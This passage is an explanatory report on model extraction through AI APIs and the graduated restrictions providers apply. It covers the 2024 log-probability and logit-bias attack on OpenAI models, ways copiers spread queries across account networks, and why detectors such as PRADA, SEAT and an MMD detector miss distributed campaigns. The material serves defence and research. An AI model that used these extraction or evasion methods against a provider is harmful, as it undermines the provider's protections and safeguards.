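# Graduated access restrictions on AI APIs when usage looks like model extraction

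## Model extraction through an API, and the restrictions a provider can apply

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the use of their AI models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request, and the company's servers run the model and return the result. The model itself, a large file of numerical weights, stays with the company. A customer can still copy the model's abilities or internal details by sending it many queries and using the answers, for example to train a rival model. This is called model extraction. Providers respond by restricting access for customers whose usage looks like extraction. A graduated restriction tightens in steps as evidence of misuse accumulates.

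### What a customer sends and receives

A request contains an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), the name of a model, the prompt, and optional settings such as the maximum length of the reply. The reply is text, measured in tokens, which are the word fragments that language models read and write. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are scores for how likely the model rated the token it chose and the closest alternatives.

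Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers usually hide or summarise this trace, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the customer's software receives the trace as an encrypted block and sends it back with each later request, so OpenAI does not have to store the trace.

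An API key belongs to an organisation, the customer's billing account, and usually to a project or workspace inside it. One person can belong to several organisations, each with its own billing and limits, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. Rate limits cap the requests and tokens an organisation may use per minute, and whichever cap the customer reaches first applies. OpenAI sets these limits per organisation and per project, not per user. An app with ten thousand users therefore looks like one customer, while one person with ten organisations looks like ten.

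The limits depend on an organisation's usage tier. OpenAI moves an organisation up through three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, as its total purchases pass set thresholds. Anthropic assigns tiers based on usage history and account standing, and may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this as part of how the company prevents fraud and abuse. Its three standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and allow from 400,000 to 2 million output tokens a minute from Claude Opus 5.5, one of its strongest models.

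The spending cap limits a copier with a small account long before the rate limit does. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, $500 buys 50 million tokens, which an account at the lowest of those rates could use up in about two hours. The obvious way to get around the cap is an account network, in which one operator runs many accounts so that each looks like a small customer.

None of these limits depends on what the customer asks. OpenAI also slows customers whose traffic climbs too fast, even when they are within their limits, and advises those above a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Someone starting to collect outputs to copy a model and a shop whose new chatbot has just become popular will both run into that rule. Volume alone is weak evidence of copying, since providers also sell bulk access. Anthropic's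 batch service, for example, accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch.

### Distillation, and why reasoning traces matter

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard technique and is legitimate when the teacher's owner permits it. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, such as ones that run on a phone. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, reserves "adversarial" for distillation by outsiders who often hide their access and break the developer's terms of use.

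Extraction is a wider term than distillation, because a copier may want something other than a capable student model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish accuracy from fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task, such as coding, and this is what distillation usually aims for. Fidelity is stricter, because the copy has to give the same output as the original for every input. An attacker may also want only a single internal fact, such as the size of one of the model's layers.

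Distillation worries security specialists because it bypasses the protections that companies have built for their model weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that it gets around the insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity that US developers spend money on, because the copier never needs the weights file. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, adds the safety concern that a student model can learn a teacher model's skill at finding software flaws without learning the safeguards that limit who may use that skill.

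Reasoning traces are the material distillers seek most. A trace shows the student model the steps that lead to the final answer, including information that the answer leaves out. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic calls transcripts of its Claude models' reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers.

OpenAI ran an internal study to measure how much a teacher model's exact reasoning traces help a student model. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student on the teacher's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One version saw what a normal user sees, which is final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. The other saw the exact traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the version with exact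 traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after the initial round of training. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after further training, this version led only at the highest computing budget tested, and the other did better at smaller budgets. The study covers one domain, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. Even if the result is accurate, it means that hiding the traces makes extraction less useful, but a student can still learn a lot from the ordinary answers.

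### The restrictions, from mildest to most severe

The provider first logs the account more closely, keeping more of its traffic or reviewing it more often, and changes nothing that the customer can see. This does not hinder a copier at first, but the record may later link the account to others. An innocent customer loses some privacy. To detect an operator who splits the work among many accounts, a provider has to pool queries from all its customers, and Carlini and colleagues list the privacy risk of such a pool as a drawback of this kind of defence.

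Added friction means small obstacles such as stricter sign-up, a delay, or a puzzle for the customer's computer to solve. Anthropic also bills persistent abusers for queries that it blocks. A check that takes an honest developer five minutes, once, takes someone opening 5,000 accounts more than 400 hours, unless they find a way to automate it. Every honest developer still loses a little time, and some potential customers will give up at the sign-up form.

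Lower rate limits reduce how many outputs someone can collect in a given time, and the quality of a student model trained on them depends partly on that number. If a provider cuts the limit to a tenth, collecting the same number takes ten times as long or ten times as many accounts. For a legitimate business, the lower limit applies to the whole organisation, so all of its users start to see errors at the same time. Software that keeps retrying makes this worse at OpenAI, where failed requests also count towards the limit.

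The next restriction is to withdraw one kind of output, such as log probabilities or summaries of reasoning, and leave the rest of the service alone. If the copier was using the API for that output, this removes most of the API's value to them. The change doesn't affect customers who never used the output, but those who built a product on it have to rebuild.

A provider can route some or all of a suspected account's requests to a weaker model without suspending the account. Someone copying the model then trains on worse outputs, possibly without knowing. A wrongly suspected customer also gets worse outputs, and may spend days rewriting prompts if the provider does not disclose the switch. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI has described detection tools that can reroute unsafe activity, although OpenAI was concerned with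 hacking, not extraction.

Altered answers are deliberately changed or weaker outputs that a provider serves to a suspected copier instead of refusing, and they are meant to spoil the copier's data. A copier who cannot tell good records from bad must check them all or discard them all. An innocent customer wrongly suspected of copying receives the same bad answers, with no error message to report. The harm depends on what the provider alters. Carlini and colleagues modified GPT-2 Small, an openly available model with an internal width of 768, so that it appeared to have a width of 1,024 when probed, and designed the change to be too small to materially affect the model's predictions. They also tried adding noise to the model's output scores, and warned that this could make a model less useful.

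Under required verification, a customer must provide proof of identity or purpose. This particularly hinders networks of fake accounts, since each invented customer now needs an invented identity. Honest customers must spend time on paperwork, and some, such as a student with no company behind them, may have nothing suitable to show. A provider can also use verification to expand access. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched OpenAI's pilot for cybersecurity work. The pilot gives vetted organisations more permissive models, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026).

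Suspension closes the account, so a copier needs a new one. New accounts seem easy to get, since OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. An honest business has one account, and its product may stop working within minutes of a suspension.

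The most severe step is a lockdown, which closes access to the API or one of its features for an account, a group of accounts, a region or everyone. Copiers who are locked out have to go through someone the provider still trusts, often a proxy reseller, which sells access to a model through accounts it controls and so hides the real user. Everyone else covered by the lockdown loses access regardless of what they did. Mild versions are common. For example, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Rate limits* guide limited the free tier to users in an "allowed geography". Anthropic went much further with Mythos Preview, which it released only to a chosen group of technology and security firms, though its concern was attacks using the model rather than copying.

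This order follows how much access the customer loses, which does not always match the harm done. A firm that loses its account knows at once and can call support or switch to a competitor, but a firm that receives altered answers may act on them for weeks.

### What the provider has to decide

Every scheme needs a trigger, the signal or threshold that causes the provider to tighten access. It might be usage volume, the wording of prompts, or signs that several accounts have one owner. Wording is a difficult signal to use because ordinary customers make the same kinds of requests as copiers. The Frontier Model Forum's list of copying methods includes asking a model to show its reasoning on hard science problems, as students often do, and asking it to explain how it graded another model's work, as developers do. A single request rarely shows whether someone is copying the model, so the provider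 has to look for a pattern and decide how much of it to wait for.

The provider must also choose whether to act on a single request, an account, a network of accounts or a feature. If it blocks one request, an honest customer loses only one answer, but a copier can reword the question and try again. Restricting an account stops a persistent copier only until they open another, and it penalises every user of a legitimate app for the behaviour of one. OpenAI's guide suggests that businesses set limits on their own users and consider manually reviewing those who exceed them, which gives part of the job to the company best placed to do it. Acting on a whole network reaches the operator, but the provider has to infer which accounts belong together, and a mistake affects many customers at once. The provider can also act on a feature, as OpenAI did when it strengthened protection of its hidden reasoning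 across users, workspaces, organisations and families of models after a campaign in July 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

The provider also has to decide how quickly to escalate restrictions and whether to tell the customer why. An explanation lets an honest customer fix the problem, but it also shows someone copying the model which behaviour to change.

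Restoring access is simple when the restriction isn't based on suspicion. An Anthropic customer who reaches the monthly spending cap gets an error message with the time access resumes, midnight UTC on the first of the next month, and can return sooner by moving to a higher tier. A fixed term works badly against suspected model extraction because a copier can wait it out. The provider can instead require verification, an appeal reviewed by a person, or a period of use with no signs of extraction.

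### The feature that closed for everyone in 2024

Work by Carlini and colleagues led to an early, well-documented restriction of this kind. With OpenAI's permission, they used ordinary API access to recover the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model, and kept the number private at OpenAI's request. They saw no obvious way to extract more than that one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. But their results were the first precise information anyone had extracted from inside a deployed model of this type.

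The attack relied on two settings, log probabilities and logit bias. Logit bias lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely to appear. Each setting has legitimate uses, but together they revealed more than the providers had intended. The researchers informed OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies changed their APIs. After OpenAI's change, logit bias still influenced what the model wrote but no longer affected the top log probabilities that the API reported. The researchers described Google's change in less detail.

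Customers found out about the change when their software behaved differently. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user dated the change to 3 March and asked for a way around it. The user had been using the bias to make the API report scores only for a chosen set of tokens. In a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user described the same behaviour as of 4 March and added that the API could now return the top 20 scores, up from five. These posts show that the change broke at least one legitimate use, but not how many customers it affected.

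OpenAI had blunter options. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack, but it would also have taken the setting away from everyone who uses it to constrain or steer a model's writing. Carlini and colleagues also suggested refusing any request that used both logit bias and log probabilities, since combining them made the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt back.

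OpenAI's response made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues developed more expensive versions that need no log probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they wrote that OpenAI appeared to be relying on this expense. They argued that the protection would not last, because after one expensive round of preparation, whose results anyone could publish and reuse, each further extraction becomes cheap. They accepted that removing logit bias would work but thought it could seriously degrade the API.

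They also questioned whether providers should close the gap. The same access lets customers check whether a provider has quietly changed the model they are paying for, and they thought this benefit outweighed the harm to the provider. Closing a feature may therefore deprive innocent customers of their only way to audit the provider.

OpenAI made its change in a single step, in response to a research report rather than any customer's behaviour. It applied to all customers, and trusted ones had no way to get the old behaviour back. Log probabilities remained available, and they still reveal information about the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues later showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 of them, from one API call, are enough to tell which number format a model uses for its output scores, though this is a far smaller leak than a layer of weights.

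## Detecting extraction in mixed traffic, and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI's 2024 change to log probabilities applied to every customer, so it needed no trigger. A provider that wants to restrict only the customers who look like copiers needs a detector, which is software that scores a stream of queries and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The provider first chooses whether to score a single request, one account's recent queries, or a window of traffic from many accounts. It then measures how ordinary traffic scores and sets the threshold so that ordinary traffic rarely crosses it.

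A detector's detection rate is the share of hostile traffic that raises an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic that does. A more sensitive threshold raises both. These rates alone don't determine how many alarms are real, because that also depends on how rare extraction is.

### Two detectors built for image classifiers

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first general detectors for model extraction. It protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as digits or road signs. People copying these models often had few real pictures, so they made synthetic ones by altering earlier pictures in steps of a fixed size.

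PRADA compares each new picture with earlier ones from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance to the nearest. For an honest client, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, as distances between randomly chosen points do. A copier's synthetic pictures cluster at a few distances because the copier controls how much each one is altered. After 100 queries, PRADA discards the extreme distances and runs a Shapiro-Wilk test, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a set of numbers fits a bell curve. A score below the threshold raises an alarm.

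On a model for handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested, two of them within 140 queries, and no simulated honest client set it off. On a model for road signs, PRADA raised no false alarms with the threshold at 0.87, but it missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 it caught all four, but it also raised many false alarms on a workload typical of a self-driving car, a series of photographs of one sign taken from closer and closer. The researchers' reported false positive rate of 0.1% at this threshold excludes that workload. They concluded that the right threshold depends on how customers use the model, and that a provider perhaps could not rely on PRADA everywhere.

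PRADA's effectiveness also depends on how the copier obtains its queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works against synthetic queries but is insensitive to attacks such as KnockoffNets, which copies a classifier by sending it pictures from other existing collections. Juuti and colleagues also accepted that a copier with enough accounts could get around PRADA, because it analyzes each client separately.

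SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes its core as a similarity encoder, a model that learns to recognise when two queries are close variants of each other. According to Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, SEAT's developers reported that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts across 13 sets of images. They also found that a copier who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, which multiplies the burden of any check at sign-up.

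### The June 2026 detector

Queries to a language model rarely carry such obvious marks, so the detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 scores them in groups. It measures how far the overall mix of queries in a window of incoming traffic differs from past honest traffic. The window can cover one account, a group of accounts, or a slice of all the API's traffic.

The provider begins by collecting past queries that it believes are honest. The researchers kept 80% of theirs as a reference pool and held back 20% to measure false positives. A sentence encoder, a small language model, then turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. For each window, which by default holds 1,500 queries, the detector draws a batch of the same size from the reference pool and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

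MMD² = S(window, window) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(window, reference)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of queries, one from each batch in the brackets. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the window holds many queries on a topic that honest customers seldom ask about, those queries resemble one another but not the reference batch, and the result rises.

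The detector repeats this with 20 random reference batches and averages the results. It then compares 1,000 pairs of honest batches and sets the threshold at the score that 95% of the pairs fall below. No step uses examples of attacks, so the provider does not need to know in advance what an attack will look like.

A threshold set this way should flag about 5% of honest windows, but the researchers measured only 0.3%. This is probably because the threshold is based on scores from single comparisons, which are noisy, while each incoming window's score is the average of 20 comparisons. When the researchers used one comparison per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

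The test data paired hostile queries from four published extraction methods with ordinary queries, in fourteen combinations. One method generates medical questions, and these were paired with medical queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another wraps questions from a reading-comprehension dataset in a prompt template, and these were paired with the original questions. The last two build queries mainly from Wikipedia text to copy models that do one language task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Their queries were paired with the models' normal inputs, such as reviews and news items.

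To imitate a copier hiding among other customers, the researchers mixed hostile queries with ordinary ones so that 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the queries in a window were hostile. At 5%, a window of 1,500 queries contains 75 hostile ones. They also tested entirely hostile and entirely honest windows. They adapted PRADA, SEAT and four other methods to use the same text encoder and honest calibration data. The table gives the percentage of windows that raised an alarm in the tests by Liu and colleagues, averaged over the fourteen pairings. Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how unusual a data point is.

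| Detector | Honest windows (false positives) | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 50% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 detector | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

PRADA and SEAT did even worse with their original scoring rules, no better than guessing on this traffic. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of hostile ones, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of hostile ones.

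With 5% hostile queries, the new detector's results varied widely around its average. It caught every window for the template method, but only 4% for two pairings in which the hostile text came from Wikipedia and closely resembled ordinary inputs. Detection also depends heavily on window size. On five representative pairings with the same share of hostile queries, the detector caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. It therefore provides little information about a new account until that account has sent a lot of queries.

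Liu and colleagues list several other limits. The reference pool has to be clean. When hostile queries made up 1% of it, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%, and when they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows. Attack queries chosen to look more ordinary were harder to catch at the 5% level, though the resulting copy was less accurate, at about 67% instead of 76%. The tests used stored query text and did not cover every language, long conversations, or tool use. Honest traffic also drifts over time, which makes an old threshold unreliable.

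Drift may be the most serious of these, because the experiment included almost no drift. The honest test windows were random samples from the same dataset as the reference pool, so the 0.3% figure reflects little more than sampling variation. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the same method on about a million real chat messages from WildChat, sorted by week. The thresholds were set for a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The method caught 60% of simulated campaigns that sent generated maths problems, 32% of those that sent generated code, and about 1% of those that sent a broad mix of generated instructions.

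Khilar's own detectors did better, with false alarms about 2% of the time on 17 later weeks of data not used to design them. But in these tests, hostile accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts monitored. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms low and still caught campaigns. The data came from people chatting and used internet addresses in place of accounts, so results could be better or worse for business traffic on an API.

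### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a provider receives 10 million requests and 1,000 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 900 real alarms and, from the other 9,999,000 requests, about 10,000 false ones. Of roughly 10,900 alarms, about 8% are real. This share is the detector's precision. With D for the detection rate, F for the false positive rate and h for the share of traffic that is hostile, the general formula is:

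precision = D × h ÷ (D × h + F × (1 − h))

Because h is so small here, even a very low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. To reach 99% precision without missing more copying, this provider would have to cut the false positive rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is hostile and how much of that the detector catches, so outsiders cannot calculate it from a false positive rate alone, such as the one Anthropic has published for its own controls.

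Scoring windows of requests does not remove the problem of false alarms. Ten million requests make about 6,700 windows of 1,500, so a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce about 20 false alarms. If all 1,000 hostile requests come from one account and fall in one window, the June detector should flag that window, but only one alarm in 21 would be real. If a copier spreads the same requests evenly over the traffic, most windows will contain none of them.

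Heavy users are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are random, and one who sends 10,000 is almost certain to get one. A provider that restricts accounts after a single flagged request would therefore restrict most of its large customers. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a way to trap copiers of medical knowledge, reports a test in which no simulated honest users set off an alarm. The most demanding of them, who asked rapid definitional questions like a student cramming for an exam, came close, with a 95th-percentile suspicion score of 0.57 against a threshold of 0.6.

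Requiring two detectors to agree could remove nearly all false alarms. If the second detector is as good as the first and their errors are independent, the pair catches 81% of the hostile requests, or 810, which is 90 fewer than one detector catches alone. Both wrongly flag the same honest request only once in a million, which leaves about 10 false alarms and raises precision to about 99%.

But this depends on the second detector wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the honest requests that the first wrongly flagged. The next table shows the effect of a larger overlap, assuming the pair still catches 810 hostile requests.

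| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 89% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 14% |

Real detectors overlap because they all measure how unusual traffic is, and an honest customer's traffic can be unusual in several ways at once. For example, a company that tests a model on thousands of maths problems sends many similar queries on one topic, so it can set off volume, similarity and topic detectors together.

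Khilar simulated this kind of customer, an honest team that runs a standard set of school maths problems from ten accounts. Three detectors, each with a false positive rate of about 2% on ordinary weeks, raised alarms in 87%, 97% and 100% of the tests. If their errors had been independent, all three would have raised alarms together less than once in 100,000 tests. The three share much of their design, but a fourth detector that only looked for spikes in the volume of particular topics still raised alarms in 46% of the tests.

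A second detector adds more if it uses different evidence from the first. Payment details and sign-up records, for example, don't change when a customer runs a maths benchmark. Khilar found that query monitoring works much better when combined with such links between accounts. A search that started from 30% of a campaign's accounts and looked for others with correlated queries recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. That result depended on tuning a threshold on the test data and knowing the campaign's size, so a provider should expect to find a smaller share.

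Providers may also struggle to measure their own precision, since they rarely find out for certain who was copying. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector on simulated user sessions, 98% of them honest. On a measure that combines precision and detection rate, the detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the simulation's true labels, but only 0.313 against the labels that a real trust and safety team would have. A team that relied on those labels might discard a good detector.

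### How much evidence each restriction needs

Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what the provider does with an alarm. Let P be the precision, H the harm of restricting an honest customer, and B the benefit of restricting a copier. A restriction does more good than harm when P × B > (1 − P) × H, or equivalently when P > H ÷ (H + B). If a wrongful suspension does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, P must exceed about 91%. If a small extra check does a twentieth as much harm to an honest customer as it does good against a copier, about 5% is enough. These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured H and B for model extraction. The provider should also calculate P for whatever it restricts, so for a suspension P is the share of flagged accounts, not requests, that belong to copiers.

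A provider can begin closer logging on weak evidence, such as a single detector's alarm, as long as it limits who reads the logs and how long it keeps them. Weak evidence can also justify minor friction, such as a small check, because an honest customer can complete it and carry on, and the provider learns something from which customers don't.

Lower rate limits need more evidence, and the amount depends on the size of the cut. A cap just above a customer's current usage stops sudden growth and does little harm to an honest customer, so a pattern that lasts for several days should be enough. Before a large cut, the provider should rule out the common honest explanations, such as a benchmark run or a product launch. This may take no more than an email. Withdrawing an output needs little evidence if the account has only just started to use it, and much more if a product already depends on it.

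Verification suits the middle of the range because it produces new evidence. At 45% precision, as in the table's third row, a provider would be wrong to suspend every customer it flagged, but it could reasonably ask them all to verify their identity. For a customer with no documents to show, that request amounts to a suspension, so the provider should have enough evidence to justify suspending them.

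Suspending an account calls for human review and at least two kinds of evidence that do not share a cause, such as query patterns and payment links. Liu and colleagues recommend human review before enforcement and a clear way to appeal, even with their low false positive rate. Khilar likewise treats an alarm as showing reviewers where to look. When Khilar's first detector fired on a simulated campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were hostile, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A provider could act on the flagged accounts after review, but would need separate evidence before restricting the others.

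A provider needs at least as strong evidence to give an account a weaker model or altered answers as it does to suspend the account. Although the account stays open, a wrongly flagged customer may never notice the change and complain, in which case the provider will record the mistake as a success.

Waiting for strong evidence also gives the copier time to collect more answers. Khilar measured the effect by training a small student model on each campaign's queries and testing it on school maths problems. A rule that acts on the first weekly alarm typically caught an undisguised campaign in week one, when the student had gained 8.8 percentage points. But it also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs that contained no campaign. A stricter rule, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, took until week three, when the student had gained 12.7 points.

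A provider can use both rules, applying a mild, reversible limit after the first alarm and suspending only accounts that also fail the stricter test. The copier then collects less during the two weeks in between, and an honest customer flagged by the first alarm faces a slowdown for that time instead of a suspension.

Khilar proposes using the mild limit as a test, in which the provider slows a suspected group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, a campaign cannot shape the baseline in advance. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. It also gave a false alarm 82% to 98% of the time for honest teams that switch to backup accounts when one slows down. A full test takes about three months.

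A precision figure for individual accounts is of little use for a lockdown, because H has to include everyone the lockdown covers, and nearly all of them will be honest. The provider needs evidence about what it is closing. OpenAI had such evidence in 2024, when researchers showed that two API settings together revealed part of a model.

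## Proof of work and QUEEN, two research designs that tighten as queries accumulate

Several researchers have tried systems that estimate how much each customer has learned about the model and restrict the customer more as that total grows. Customers who have learned little barely notice the restriction. The provider also doesn't have to decide, at some threshold, that a customer is a suspect, as it would if it relied on a detector.

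Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, developed an early version for decision trees, models that classify a case through a series of simple tests. Their monitor trains its own tree on each customer's queries and answers, then measures how well that tree classifies cases that the model's owner supplies. The customer's extraction status is this tree's score as a percentage of the score of the owner's tree. Above a threshold, the monitor warns the owner. The warning has no effect on the customer, although the researchers suggested that owners could price queries according to the status.

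### Proof of work

Proof of work began as a defence against junk email and floods of traffic. A computer must solve a small puzzle before a server will handle its request, which takes almost no computation for an occasional visitor but a lot for a mass sender. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) required customers to solve such a puzzle before receiving each answer from a model, and made the puzzle harder as a customer's queries revealed more.

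The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with at least k zeros. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of seemingly random bits, so the computer has to guess. It needs 2^k guesses on average, which means each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

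To estimate what a query reveals, the researchers borrowed from differential privacy, the mathematical study of how much a result gives away about the data behind it. The provider divides its training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, 50 or 250 of them in the experiments. This panel votes on every query. If nearly all its members agree, the answer hardly depends on any particular part of the data, so the query reveals little and has a low cost. The calculation uses the chance q that random noise in the count would change the winner:

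q = ½ × the sum, over the losing classes, of erfc((winner's votes − that class's votes) ÷ 2σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls smoothly from 2 to 0. With 250 votes and σ = 10, a split of 240 to 10 makes q practically zero, while a split of 130 to 120 makes it about 24%. The panel only determines how much computation the customer must do, and the customer still gets the original model's unaltered answer.

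The server adds each cost to the customer's running total. It uses past honest traffic to predict an ordinary customer's total after the same number of queries, then calculates the gap x between the two totals. It sets the target time for the next puzzle to a^x, with a = 1.0075 in the experiments, so the work doubles with every 93 units of gap. The server then converts this time into a number of zeros.

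The formula as printed can't be the whole calculation. For the final total of one copier of a handwritten-digit model, it gives about 22 years of work, but the paper reports six hours. The measured times are a better guide, and the table gives those of Dziedzic and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The protected model classified 95.6% of test pictures correctly.

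| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, with pictures like the training data | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Copier with similar pictures and a more efficient training method | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Copier with pictures from another collection | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
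| Copier with machine-generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The researchers had allowed an ordinary user's time to double, but on the three main datasets it rose by only 3%, 14% and 23%. Copiers who used pictures from another collection took between 40 and 290 times as long. But the most successful copier in the table spent no more time than an ordinary user, because it had pictures like those the model was trained on and so its queries were ordinary. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such pictures may be hard to collect. That is a weaker obstacle for someone copying a chatbot's skill at maths, because maths questions are easy to find.

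Even the 24 hours is only one day of work for one computer. The researchers note that faster hardware shortens the wait and that a copier can spread many puzzles across machines at once, so a small computing bill may still be small after a hundredfold increase. Puzzles also waste electricity. In a shorter account for general readers, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot mention charging more for revealing queries instead. The defence also slows the provider's responses. Labelling 64 CIFAR-10 pictures took 0.25 seconds without estimating how much the queries revealed, and 1.03 seconds with that step.

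The team also tested a copier who knows the exact cost of each query and picks those with the lowest cost. In a variant that estimates cost from the nearest training examples, this copier used outside pictures to copy a model that reads house numbers. The copying took 254 seconds, about as long as an ordinary user takes, and the copy was 88.3% accurate. The same strategy still took almost seven hours on handwritten digits and 39 hours on CIFAR-10. A real copier would struggle to know the costs exactly, since computing them requires the provider's training data.

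### QUEEN

QUEEN, short for query unlearning, changes the answers without slowing the customer down. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built it on the way a classifier groups pictures of the same class into clusters internally. They found that a model trained on handwritten digits near the centres of these clusters did better than one trained on digits from the edges, and concluded that queries near a centre reveal the most.

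QUEEN places every picture on a two-dimensional map and draws a circle around the centre of each class. The circle's radius, D, is the average distance of the class's training pictures from the centre. A query at distance d from the centre gets the score

s = ½ × erfc((d − D) ÷ D)

which is about 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge of the circle. Queries outside the circle don't count towards the total. Neither do queries that land within a small distance r of one already counted. For each class, QUEEN then calculates

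total = (r² ÷ D²) × the sum of s² over the counted queries

This is roughly the share of the circle that the customer's queries have covered, if each query covers a small disc. The main experiments set r to 0.005 and the threshold to 0.2. If D were 40 times r, a customer would cross the threshold after about 380 counted queries at the centre of a class, or 1,280 at the edge.

Below the threshold, a query inside the circle gets the model's true probabilities. Above it, a new query gets false probabilities, but a near-repeat of an old query still gets true ones. (This follows the paper's step-by-step procedure, since its list of cases is worded differently.) To make the false answers harmful, the provider trains small models to imitate what a copier's model would currently predict. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the small models predict 0.7, QUEEN returns 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5. Training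 on that answer pushes the copier's prediction down by 0.2, when the true answer would have pushed it up by 0.2.

QUEEN alters its answers to queries outside the circles, starting with the first. It shifts the picture's position towards the most distant class and stops just before the top label changes, so the label stays the same but the probabilities make the classification look close.

Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN on four image datasets, with copiers who sent 50,000 queries. Each cell in the table gives percent accuracy without QUEEN, then with it. The last column shows the best result from any copier, including those who tried to reconstruct the true probabilities.

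| Collection | Protected model | Copy trained on the probabilities as returned | Copy trained on top labels only | Best copy by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7 → 90.0 | 87.4 → 10.0 | 83.8 → 81.2 | 87.4 → 84.2 |
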